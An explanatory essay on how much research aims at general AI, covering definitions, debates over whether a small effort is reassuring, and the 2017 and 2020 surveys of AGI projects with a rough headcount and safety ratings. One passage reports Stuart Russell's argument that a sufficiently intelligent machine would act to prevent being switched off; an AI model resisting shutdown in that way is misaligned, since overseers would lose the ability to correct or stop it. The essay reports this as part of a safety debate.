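# How much research aims at general AI, and whether a small effort is reassuring

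## General AI, narrow AI and what it means for research to be neglected

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, recognising a face or translating a letter. Most AI researchers have built systems for particular tasks. A smaller number have tried to build a machine with general intelligence, able to switch from one kind of problem to another as a person does. Because so few researchers work on general AI, some people infer that it must be a long way off. Others worry that hardly anyone is paying attention to it, so it could arrive before anyone has prepared.

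AI research originally aimed at general intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction he has since kept up to date, the computer scientist Pei Wang writes that mainstream researchers turned to specialised problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. Calls for general-purpose systems returned between about 2004 and 2007. Around 40 researchers met for a workshop in 2006, and because the mainstream did not widely share their outlook, they started their own conference in 2008 and journal in 2009. They called their subject artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to Wang, many of them consider it the same as the original AI.

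### Narrow, general and strong AI

A narrow AI system does one task or a small set of related tasks. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. It could beat him at chess and perhaps multiplication, but nothing else.

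AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, is a harder case. It won four of its five games of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter in a 2021 report from a long-running Stanford University study of the field, classes AlphaGo as narrow because the finished program could only play Go. But the method that produced it was general, so people working on a narrow system can develop a technique that is useful for much else.

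General AI is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as people. There is no agreed example, so writers describe an imaginary one. A University of Otago page, for instance, describes a single system that plays chess, recognises faces, holds a conversation and learns as effectively as a human. Definitions vary widely in how much they require. Fitzgerald and colleagues require reasoning across a wide range of domains, and add that an AI can be general without being especially advanced. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, require at least human-level ability in every cognitive domain. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine with the all-round competence of a six-year-old might meet the definition from Fitzgerald and colleagues but would fail the other two.

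Strong AI is an older term with two uses. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used it for the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, if a computer runs the right program and its answers in Chinese pass for a native speaker's, it understands Chinese. Many later writers dropped the philosophy and used the term for general AI. *Stronger* (Craft, 2016), for example, contrasts Siri and IBM's Watson with the "strong" AI that a small community of scientists was working toward. A machine could fit the second use without fitting the first. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI requires a machine that could replace human brains in running a factory or planning a battle, but expressly leaves open whether it is conscious.

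Language models make the line between narrow and general hard to draw. They are trained on what looks like a single task, predicting missing words in text, but the models behind ChatGPT can translate, summarise, write computer programs and answer questions about law or chemistry. In 2021 AI100 still classed every leading application of AI as narrow, but it described the transformer, the neural network design these models use, as a promising tool for more general systems. Two years later, in an essay titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig proposed replacing a yes-or-no test with a scorecard covering topics, tasks, languages, kinds of input and output, and the ability to follow instructions.

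Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Wang separates four readings of it. General AI might be AI that can solve all problems, an aim no AGI researcher has proposed; AI that can solve all problems humans can solve; AI that can solve all problems a computer could in principle solve; or AI that can *try* any problem someone can represent to it, and get better with experience. People who see language models as the road to general AI usually have human-solvable problems in mind. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight notions of generality in use within machine learning, among them the variety of tasks a model can do and its performance on tasks it did not meet in training. A model could do a wide variety of tasks and still do badly on new ones. Some writers avoid the question by using a third term. Bengio,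 Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write of "general-purpose AI systems".

The definition of general AI greatly affects any count of research on it. An engineer who improves a commercial language model is working on general AI if the scorecard defines it, but may not be if it means a machine that can learn any new job from experience. Depending on the definition, general AI is either the main business of several very large companies or the work of a few dozen groups.

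### Three meanings of "little research"

Someone who calls a line of research neglected may mean that few people work on it or that it makes up a small share of its field. They may also mean that the effort is small for what is at stake, just as two lifeguards are enough for a hotel pool but too few for a crowded beach. Fitzgerald and colleagues touch on all three meanings. They found 72 active AGI projects in 2020, note that most AI research and development was narrow, and describe stakes that range from solving the world's problems to human extinction.

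Head count and share can move in opposite directions. The figures below are invented.

| | Start | Ten years later | After a funding collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI researchers | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Researchers on general AI | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| Share on general AI | 10% | 2% | 4% |

Over the first ten years, the number of people working on general AI quadruples. The whole field grows twentyfold, so their share falls to a fifth of what it was (4 ÷ 20). A share falls whenever the whole grows by a larger factor than the part. One observer could correctly report a boom over that decade by counting general AI researchers, and another could correctly report a decline by measuring their share of the field. Then funding falls and half the general AI researchers leave, but their share doubles because the whole field shrinks by three quarters.

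Head count is the better measure of how much work gets done, while share better reflects what researchers and their funders think is worth doing. Past spending on big projects is one possible yardstick for judging whether an effort is small for its stakes. Levin and Maas put the cost of developing LIGO, the American gravitational wave detector, at under $33 million a year. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which governments saw as matters of national survival or supremacy, each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. A programme with $100 million a year would have about three times LIGO's annual development budget and one eight-hundredth of Apollo's peak budget, scaled to the 2020 economy. Philanthropists use a formula that combines scarcity and stakes to estimate the value of extra effort.

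### The argument for reassurance

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often argue that few people are trying to build general AI, so it is far off and preparation can wait. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many versions of this argument to dispute them. One is Erik Larson's claim that researchers are not doing the hard work that general AI would take, because practical applications have drawn them away. Another compares worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

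The step from "few people" to "preparation can wait" rests on four premises:

1. Only research that carries the label "general" counts.
2. The effort will stay small.
3. Success takes many people and many years.
4. Once the effort grows, there will be time to prepare.

If research on translation or image recognition also brings general AI closer, a count of self-declared AGI projects leaves out most of the relevant work. When research aimed at one goal helps with another, this is called spillover. The argument that a small effort is reassuring holds only if spillover from narrow research is slight. The page *superintelligence is coming soon*, on the website AI Myths, comes close to claiming this when it says that progress in AI has consisted of solving narrow tasks and that general AI is only "an aspiration of some researchers".

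The small number of people working on general AI today supports a late arrival date only if that number stays low or grows slowly, which is a forecast. One reason to expect this is that the causes of the scarcity may persist. General AI is hard, while narrow systems are useful now and tend to attract careers and budgets for that reason.

A small research effort can also be a sign that AGI is not close. Levin and Maas observed in 2020 that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. They reasoned that those companies would have been spending far more on AGI if anyone could have made a convincing case that it was within reach. This argument infers what well-informed people probably know from how they behave, rather than inferring slow progress from a small number of researchers, so its strength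 depends on how good those people's judgement is.

Levin and Maas point to precedent for the view that AGI will need many people and many years. The atomic bomb, the moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all took large-scale engineering, and they see no compelling reason to expect AGI to be different. They add that money sometimes fails to help because a problem has too little "surface area", meaning that it doesn't readily divide into parts that many people can work on at once. A government that had spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, since nobody yet knew what the parts were.

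The premise about preparation is separate from the others. Even if general AI is fifty years away, waiting could be a mistake if the preparations take sixty. Waiting leaves enough time only if the period between the first visible growth in effort and the arrival of general AI is at least as long as the preparations take. With ten years' warning, safety work that takes five years can wait, but work that takes fifteen would finish five years late. Some sceptics add that early work would be wasted anyway. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, compares designing safety mechanisms for AGI now to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of a car.

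### The argument for concern

The opposing argument, which starts from the same observation, is that a small research base can grow or succeed quickly, with little warning and little safety work done. A person could accept some parts of this argument and reject the rest.

A neglected field may still hold easy advances that someone would probably have tried already if thousands of people had been searching for decades. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that researchers sidelined deep learning, the approach behind today's leading systems, for decades and for reasons that proved misguided, while industry put its money into expert systems. In an extreme case described by Levin and Maas, one late discovery in mathematics or neuroscience takes almost no resources to apply and turns existing systems into AGI. They would find this surprising, given the precedents, but they do not rule it out.

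Small AI projects can gain funding quickly. OpenAI had only 150 employees when Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, according to *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022), and an even smaller team was in charge of GPT-3, its most advanced language model at the time. The six Chinese projects in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) were all small, but some belonged to large organisations "with the resources to scale quickly". Levin and Maas think that governments could move more abruptly than companies, because once the remaining work looks like engineering problems, each government may reason that if it can sprint to AGI, its rivals can too, and start at once.

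Small projects are also hard to find. The 2017 survey found 45 active projects. When Fitzgerald and colleagues searched again three years later, using more databases and suggestions from readers, they concluded that 70 had been active in 2017. Even 70 is a lower bound, since they relied on published information and searched mainly in English.

Safety work may be as scarce as general AI research itself. Most of the 72 projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues found in 2020 were not active on safety. If one in twenty of the 400 general AI researchers in the invented table worked on safety, there would be 20 safety researchers. If capability research then grew tenfold in a few years, there would still be 20 until someone recruited more. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy stress that safety mechanisms may take longer to develop than general AI does. They also quote a reply to the Mars comparison: people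 are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable, so a closer analogy would be planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Researchers' testimony and counts of projects, papers, people and money are evidence about whether the label "general AI" covers the relevant research and whether the effort will stay small. Historical cases and forecasting models are evidence about how many people and years success takes. Together with counts of safety researchers, they also help in judging whether there will be time to prepare.

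## What researchers said about who was working on general AI

The founders of AI said they wanted to build general intelligence. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. One of the seven problems they listed was how a machine might improve itself.

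### The turn to narrow AI

By the 1980s most AI researchers were not working on general AI. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, wrote in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that researchers had moved from general-purpose programs to what he called performance programs, which were highly competent within one area of expertise. The best known were expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that AI researchers no longer talked about replicating the full power of human intelligence. Doyle's 1996 review divided the field into ten areas, one of which was cognitive modelling, where researchers try to build integrated systems that reproduce features of human thought.

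Participants most often gave difficulty as the reason. In *Routes to the Summit*, Nilsson compared human-level AI to a mountain that nobody had climbed. Brooks (2018) thought that the goal of human-level intelligence had attracted most researchers into AI during its first sixty years. He wrote that they had worked hard and some had been brilliant, so their lack of success showed how difficult the goal was.

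Researchers also felt pressure to produce something useful. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy wrote that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many colleagues to redefine AI, which he thought was a mistake. They had settled for programs that work with a limited range of information and leave the rest of the task to people. A chess program, for example, needs only the rules and the position on the board, whereas someone planning a holiday may need to know about anything from a rail strike to a friend's allergy. Hayes-Roth (1997) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that a field should be able to show incremental progress, and thought that many researchers and funders agreed. This standard favours specialised work. A team improving a medical diagnosis program can report a lower error rate every year, but a team trying to build a general reasoner may have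 nothing to report for a decade.

In the mid-1980s, the early success of expert systems filled AI conferences and set off a boom in North American start-ups. Investors and researchers expected too much, and the boom ended in a period of disillusionment known as an AI winter. Most of the failed products were narrow, so their failure was weak evidence against general AI, but it gave researchers a reason to promise less.

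These reasons support different conclusions about how far away general AI is. If researchers avoid working on it because earlier attempts failed, the small effort is a sign that general AI is hard to build, but if they avoid it because funders only pay for more modest projects, the small effort is a sign of what funders want. AI researchers reported both kinds of reason, and their accounts don't show how much each one mattered.

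### Hype, reputation and a separate community

Some researchers also feared for their reputations. Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at Google and the Chinese search company Baidu, co-organised a workshop on human-level AI in the mid-2000s at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Nearly 17 years later, in a letter titled *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, he wrote that the subject had been controversial then and still was. Entrepreneurs could argue that even a 1% chance of building general AI made a company very valuable. (On paper, a 1% chance of a trillion dollars is worth $10 billion.) Ng said the hype led many respectable scientists to avoid talking about the subject. He compared it to cold fusion, which had failed for decades to deliver the cheap, unlimited electricity people hoped for, so that for a time even responsible scientists risked their reputations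 by discussing it.

Ng dates the worst of the hype to about a decade before his letter, which is too late to explain why researchers turned away from general AI in the 1970s and 1980s. But the stigma was older than that, since Wang says general-purpose systems and human-level AI became "less taboo" only in the mid-2000s, after several decades of stigma, and were still far from popular then.

In 1995 Nilsson believed that AI was starting a second transition, back toward programs with general, humanlike competence. Ten years later he was still making the case for such programs, in an article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". He argued that true human-level AI could do most of the work people do for pay, and that researchers should build a general system that people could teach to do any of these jobs, rather than a special-purpose program for each one. He also proposed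 an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes this test and treats a better-known challenge, making coffee in any randomly chosen home, as a special case of it.

Other researchers formed their own community. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling a book called *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2001. It came out in 2006, the year of the workshop that led to the AGI conference and journal. In the introduction to the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel answered eight common objections, including that it was too early to work on AGI, that AGI was nothing but hype, and that existing AI research already covered it. Members of the new community were probably hearing objections like these from colleagues.

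Researchers working on general AI did not agree on what to build. Some wanted to simulate the structure of the brain, some to reproduce human behaviour, and others to work from general principles of rationality. A conference and a journal gave them somewhere to publish, but may also have made them easier for everyone else to ignore. This kind of stigma can sustain itself, because when capable researchers avoid a subject that looks disreputable, it produces less good work and continues to look disreputable.

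### "Nobody's even trying"

A graduate researcher in AI made the argument for reassurance most clearly in *It's Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI*, an essay for Motherboard, Vice's technology site. The essay begins with an answer the physicist Stephen Hawking gave on Reddit "earlier this month", comparing humanity to an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric project. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) dates the comparison to 2015, and Hawking's answers appeared that October, so the essay is almost certainly from October 2015.

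The writer thought there was a decent chance that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence and that people would need ways to contain them. The disagreement was about timing. Elon Musk had warned that AI capable of serious damage was five to ten years away. Others allowed that it might take longer but expected a sudden jump from unimpressive systems to astonishing ones. The writer's case against both goes roughly like this:

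1. Both warnings assume that progress so far has brought general AI much closer, and that people are actively trying to build it.
2. Progress so far has been in narrow AI. Each system depends on shortcuts specific to its task, so what it learns is no use for anything else.
3. Almost nobody is trying to build general AI. The few who claim to be are on the fringe of the field, and their work rarely impresses anyone.
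4. Other researchers have little reason to join them, because narrow AI still offers so many easy successes.
5. Creating general AI will take thousands of researchers and decades of dedicated work. It won't come from an accident or a lone genius.
6. General AI is therefore a long way off. Nobody knows what it will look like either, so preparing for it is unnecessary and almost impossible.

The second step draws on the writer's experience building systems that interpret human language. The writer had recently spent a week trying and failing to get one to handle sentences containing the word "and". A system that had learned to tell Jeeps from golf carts could not determine which would carry more cargo. Almost nobody had worked on machines that redesign themselves, a problem on the Dartmouth list sixty years earlier.

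But the writer also allowed that deep learning or transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another, might develop into something broader. If so, narrow research contributed to general AI, as the later rise of language models suggests. Nilsson had described another route in 1995, when he expected general programs to use specialised ones as tools, as people do. The Motherboard writer rejected the idea of combining narrow systems, arguing that each one's knowledge was too specific to help the others.

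The third step was an exaggeration even at the time. DeepMind, whose founders openly aimed at general AI, had belonged to Google since 2014, so it was more than the "few scrappy startup employees" who the writer said would never succeed.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, for which the writer offers no evidence beyond the difficulty of the problem. Suppose "thousands" means 2,000 people and "decades" means 20 years. The job would then take 40,000 person-years of full-time work. A hundred people would need 400 years, which is very reassuring. But 20,000 people could finish in two years if the work divided perfectly between them. The argument is reassuring about a field that might grow only if general AI would take decades *however many people worked on it*.

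The writer's main concession relies on the same assumption. The writer says there may be a pressing need to worry once the prerequisites for general AI become "a serious and fruitful line of research". This rule is sensible if decades of work still remain at that point, but otherwise it could trigger too late, because people only learn that a line of research is fruitful once it has produced results. The stigma could delay that recognition further, since scientists who avoid the words "general AI" will be slow to announce progress on it. Several very large companies now describe general AI as their goal, so by the writer's own test the time to worry has arguably come.

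### Overpopulation on Mars

The Motherboard essay ends with a comparison that Ng had made several months earlier, while he was chief scientist at Baidu. It comes from an interview, *The case against killer robots*, which the robotics site Robohub linked to on 27 February 2015 and Splinter hosts in full. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution in crowded Martian colonies, and anyone who ignored them would seem heartless, but that it wouldn't be productive to work on the problem now.

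Ng thought dangerous AI was very far off, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years, so he had no idea how to do useful work on it. As evidence that it was far off, he cited machine translation. The best systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, yet they translated worse than people, who could read only a small fraction of it in a lifetime. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

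The translation example is good evidence that the systems of 2015 lacked something important, but it doesn't show how long finding the missing ideas would take. Ng admitted that he didn't know. Nilsson, asked when machines would be able to do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Both had spent years in AI and took human-level AI seriously as a goal, but their guesses about when it would arrive were centuries apart.

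Ng also spoke of machines turning evil, and said that most people he talked to saw no path to sentience or consciousness. Hawking's anthill comparison doesn't depend on machines being evil, sentient or conscious. The engineers in it have nothing against ants, but they are good at building dams and the ants are in the way, so they flood the anthill.

Ng kept using the comparison. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he made it at a conference in March 2016, where he was more concerned about robots taking people's jobs. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a 2017 column by Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, has a version in which people "have not even set foot on the planet yet". That wording is closer to the Motherboard essay, because it gives the lack of a first step as the reason not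 to worry. In Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, Ng also said that almost all recent AI projects were for specialised tasks, and that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

### What critics replied

The Motherboard essay seems to have drawn no direct reply, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about AI, had already disputed the idea that people would have time to react. In a 2008 paper that Shermer quotes, he imagined a human mind running a million times faster than normal. It would get through a year of thinking every 31 seconds, and a thousand years in under nine hours. He warned that by the time a person thought "I should do something", it would be too late. The essay writer knew of the sudden-jump argument and answered that nobody was working on general AI. That is a reason to expect a late start, but it has no bearing on how fast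 AI would advance afterwards.

*Superintelligence FAQ*, loosely adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, dates from soon after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. One of its first questions is whether it's too early to worry, given that AI isn't yet as clever as a rat, and the answer starts with "Maybe". A third of the FAQ is about a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to abilities far beyond human ones, and how that possibility should affect people's concern. Motherboard also published the opposing case. *Superintelligence and Fear Mongering* pointed out that people are bad at judging which dangers to fear. For example, they worry about terrorism, though falling furniture is more likely to kill them.

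The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the most direct reply to Ng in October 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he objected that preparing could take a long time. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to act if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Russell also wrote the reply that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quoted, about moving to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

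The asteroid example shows that a danger being far off is not enough reason to wait. It is a weaker reply to Ng's second point, that he didn't know what useful work to do. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and start designing a way to deflect it, but in 2015 nobody knew how a general AI would work. Russell answered that one fault was already visible. AI researchers usually build machines to pursue a fixed objective, and people can't specify what they want completely and correctly. He cited social media algorithms that maximise clicks by manipulating what users want. If he is right that this fault would carry over to far more capable machines, researchers can start work on it without knowing how those machines will be built.

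Shermer gave a different defence of waiting in his column. He argued that AI had developed more slowly than people predicted, which left time to add safeguards at each stage. He quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous AI developing and turn the computers off. Russell thought that noticing wouldn't be enough, because a machine will fail at its goal if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent one will take steps to prevent that. He wrote that expecting to "just switch it off" is like expecting to beat AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares.

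### Motives and blind spots

Nearly everyone in this debate had a reason to favour one side. The entrepreneurs Ng described could raise money by exaggerating how close general AI was, while academics could protect their reputations by playing it down. Ng worked for a company that sold AI. Russell directs a research centre devoted to keeping AI under human control, so he had an interest in the problem being urgent. A 2016 report from AI100 described superhuman robots as probably not even possible. Russell said he had never before seen serious AI researchers take that view in public, and he suspected that they were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as attacks.

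People who said they were building general AI were not necessarily the ones who feared it. According to Wang, most AGI researchers think, on current evidence, that their work will benefit humanity. But in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, Rahtz (2017) wrote that he had entered AI with nothing but excitement and, after two years, felt a "persistent sense of unease".

Daily work can also mislead researchers about what is possible. A commenter on *An AI New Timer*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argued that researchers have to do so much work to produce a single special-purpose system that they wrongly conclude general-purpose systems are impossible. Evolution produced many specialised animal minds before it produced people, who are general. The Motherboard writer's week with the word "and" could lead to the same mistake, because it is much stronger evidence about one language system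 in 2015 than about what the field would find next.

Researchers' public statements could also differ from their hopes. Brooks's two remarks can both be true if most people joined the field because they dreamed of human-level intelligence, then stopped talking about it after they joined. Their testimony is good evidence of which aims they could admit to and which kinds of work earned them money and respect.

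Researchers' remarks are a poor guide to how much work anyone did. In his letter, Ng wistfully recalls a time when a larger percentage of deep learning researchers, though still "a very small group", studied algorithms that might help to mimic how the brain learns. He gives no numbers, and the share could have fallen while the number of people rose. Neither Ng nor anyone else could have known at the time which projects would matter.

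## Counting projects that set out to build general AI

In 2017 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, set out to list every active project trying to build general AI. Earlier surveys had compared the designs of selected systems. Baum was more interested in who might need regulating, and where, so both two-person companies and famous laboratories mattered to him. Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, repeated the search in 2020.

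### How they searched

For the first survey, Baum went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the AGI journal, seven years of papers from the AGI conference and two online lists of projects. He also searched Google and Google Scholar for keywords and followed up the results. These sources favour academics, who publish papers, and a company that published nothing would have been easy to miss. For the second survey, he and his co-authors added the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub and suggestions from readers.

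A project qualified if it called itself an AGI project, or if it was trying to build something that Fitzgerald and colleagues considered to be AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). It also had to be active, meaning that it had made a visible update within a three-year period, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The update didn't have to show any progress, and a project that disbanded in 2019 still counted as active for 2020. The list includes Brain2Bot, a Nevada company whose founder ran it only until 2019, and Astrum, which may have had no full-time staff after its founder took another job. The 2020 total is therefore the number of projects that showed some activity between 2018 and 2020, and fewer may have been running at any one time.

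Fitzgerald and colleagues rated each project's size mainly by its full-time staff:

- Small: about 5 or fewer
- Small-medium: about 5 to 15
- Medium: about 15 to 30
- Medium-large: about 30 to 50
- Large: about 50 or more

If a project didn't list its staff, the survey team looked for them on LinkedIn. If only part of a group worked on general AI, the team rated only that part. Microsoft Research AI, for example, had more than 100 researchers, but much of their work wasn't specifically about general AI, so the team rated it medium-large. The ratings also depended on funding, publications and outside collaborators, so they are rougher than they would seem from the staff numbers. Ten size ratings changed between the two surveys only because the rating rules had changed.

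Fitzgerald and colleagues separately listed another 39 entries that claimed a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. Most were small companies on Crunchbase or GitHub pages that their owners had tagged "AGI". One was a checkers program, and another was a code library for handling dates and times. A company called MetaQuants advertised an investment platform that used AGI, but its website didn't work. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that some of these people were using the term to attract attention, but allowed that others might have been doing real work that wasn't public. Ng had described respectable scientists avoiding the subject because of the hype, but by 2020 some small companies apparently thought the label would help them.

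### What they found

The table compares three sets of projects: those Baum found in 2017, all those active in 2017 according to the 2020 search, and those active in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues rated all three sets by their 2020 rules.

| | Found in 2017 | Active in 2017, on the later search | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All projects** | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| In private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
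| In academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| **Size:** small | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Safety:** active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |

Better searching accounts for nearly all of the 60% rise in the count over three years, from 45 projects to 72. Of the 72 projects, 33 had been in the first survey and 39 were new to the second. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 26 of the 39 through Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions. With only the 2017 methods, they would have found 46 projects, one more than Baum did.

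The first survey had missed at least 25 projects, of which 15 were small, nine were small-medium and one was medium. Baum could not have found six of them in 2017, because their websites didn't exist yet. Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that about six more projects probably couldn't be found in 2020. That estimate covers only projects that eventually go public, and neither survey counts projects that stay secret.

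Although the total barely changed between 2017 and 2020, 13 projects stopped and 15 started. The number in academic institutions fell from 21 to 15, even though interest in AI was growing quickly. Many academic projects depended on one or two people. SNePS, at the State University of New York at Buffalo, had been publishing since 1969 and ended when its leaders retired. Other academics left for companies or other projects. As the Motherboard writer would have expected, the boom in AI was evidently not drawing universities toward general AI, but it may have helped small companies form.

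The projects were also concentrated geographically. In 2017, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, all the larger ones were in the United States or allied countries. In 2020 the United States had 32 of the 72 projects and China had five. Nine of the 72 had military connections, mostly through grants for basic research. One exception was Cyc, a Texas project to give computers common sense, whose parent company had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign that any government was pursuing general AI for major strategic purposes, though public records would be unlikely to reveal a secret programme.

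### A rough headcount

Fitzgerald and colleagues did not estimate how many people worked on the 72 projects. The estimate below multiplies the number of projects in each size range by the midpoint of that range. The top range has no upper limit, so the calculation assumes 100 people for each project in it.

| Size | Projects | Assumed staff per project | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 2.5 | 75 |
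| Small-medium | 23 | 10 | 230 |
| Medium | 13 | 22.5 | 292.5 |
| Medium-large | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Large | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| **Total** | **72** | | **1,077.5, or about 1,100** |

The four large projects account for 37% of this total, and their size is its least certain part. They were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain simulation projects in Lausanne, Switzerland: Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote only that the largest projects had more than 100 full-time staff. OpenAI had 150 employees when Microsoft invested in it. The European Commission had committed $1 billion over ten years to the Human Brain Project, enough to pay for 500 people at $200,000 each per year. The total would be about 880 people if the four projects averaged 50 each, and about 2,700 if they averaged 500, with three quarters of those people in the four projects.

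The headcount for the other 68 projects is also uncertain, but it lies between 370 people, if every project was at the bottom of its range, and 985, if every project was at the top. The count also includes some double counting, since Ben Goertzel led two of the projects.

Some people would not count the Swiss projects as attempts to build general AI. Blue Brain's stated goal was to simulate a mouse brain. Fitzgerald and colleagues included both projects because they treat a computer simulation of a whole brain as a kind of AGI, but they excluded the BRAIN Initiative, a large American research programme, as basic neuroscience. Classifying the Swiss projects as neuroscience too would lower the estimate by 200.

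Even a rough headcount gives a different picture from a count of projects. The 25 projects that Baum missed were more than a third of those active in 2017, but on the same assumptions they had about 150 people, or a seventh of the total. The Motherboard writer's "few scrappy startup employees" fairly describes many projects on the list. Almost three quarters of the listed projects were small or small-medium, but these had fewer than 30% of the people.

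The headcount also affects how reassuring the Motherboard argument is. The totals of 1,100 and 2,700 people differ only because of a guess about four organisations, but if general AI would take 40,000 person-years of work, the smaller group would need about 36 years and the larger about 15.

The surveys can show only a limited amount about growth at the same four organisations, because a project could grow from 60 people to 1,000 and still be rated large. Fitzgerald and colleagues could therefore correctly report that the field had changed little since 2017 while DeepMind or OpenAI was expanding rapidly.

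More staff don't necessarily bring a project closer to success. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a rough proxy for a project's ability to build general AI, but warned that it could be misleading. They also thought that a small, underfunded group might succeed first through luck, which is part of the argument for concern. Project leaders' own predictions didn't help much either. Wang suggested in 2011 that his system, NARS, might reach human level by 2021. According to its website, Big Mother, a nonprofit project in Britain, might run for 50 to 100 years.

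### What the projects did about safety

In 2020, 18 of the 72 projects were active on safety, meaning they had some dedicated effort to address it. Another 12 were moderate, meaning they acknowledged safety problems but had no dedicated work on them. Four were dismissive, and Fitzgerald and colleagues could not find enough information to classify the other 38.

Some of the 38 may have worked on safety without publicising it, so the survey could overstate the neglect of safety. However, Fitzgerald and colleagues were generous in counting projects as active on safety. DeepMind and OpenAI collaborated on safety research, but Cyc qualified because a partner company's website said that its software gave logical justifications for its conclusions. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, qualified by describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable and reliable. Software that can explain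 its conclusions may be easier to check, but a sentence on a website is poor evidence that anyone is working out how to control a general AI. Probably fewer than 18 projects were doing serious safety research.

Fitzgerald and colleagues criticised academic projects in particular for neglecting safety. Five of the 13 purely academic projects were active or moderate on safety (38%), compared with 19 of the 42 purely corporate ones (45%). The gap would have closed if one more of the 13 had been active or moderate, so the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion about universities and companies in general.

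The projects that dismissed catastrophic risk from AI did so for different reasons from the sceptics who said that nobody was trying to build general AI. Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta was trying to build general AI from a theory of the human brain, said he didn't see machine intelligence "posing any threat to humanity". Cerenaut Research, an Australian project, argued that talk of distant catastrophes distracted people from harm that AI was already causing.

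### Leaving out deep learning

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out any project that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless its stated goal was to build AGI. This decision probably affected their results more than any other. There were too many deep learning projects to examine one by one, and including them would have led to the "unremarkable finding that there is a lot of active deep learning work". Experts also disagreed about whether researchers could extend deep learning to general AI, or whether it was fundamentally limited and general AI would need other kinds of algorithm.

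Deep learning groups had to declare that they aimed to build AGI, but the rule was less strict for other approaches. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that not every project on their list called itself an AGI project. ACT-R, a long-running project at Carnegie Mellon University that simulates human thought, qualified even though its website presented it as academic research on cognition.

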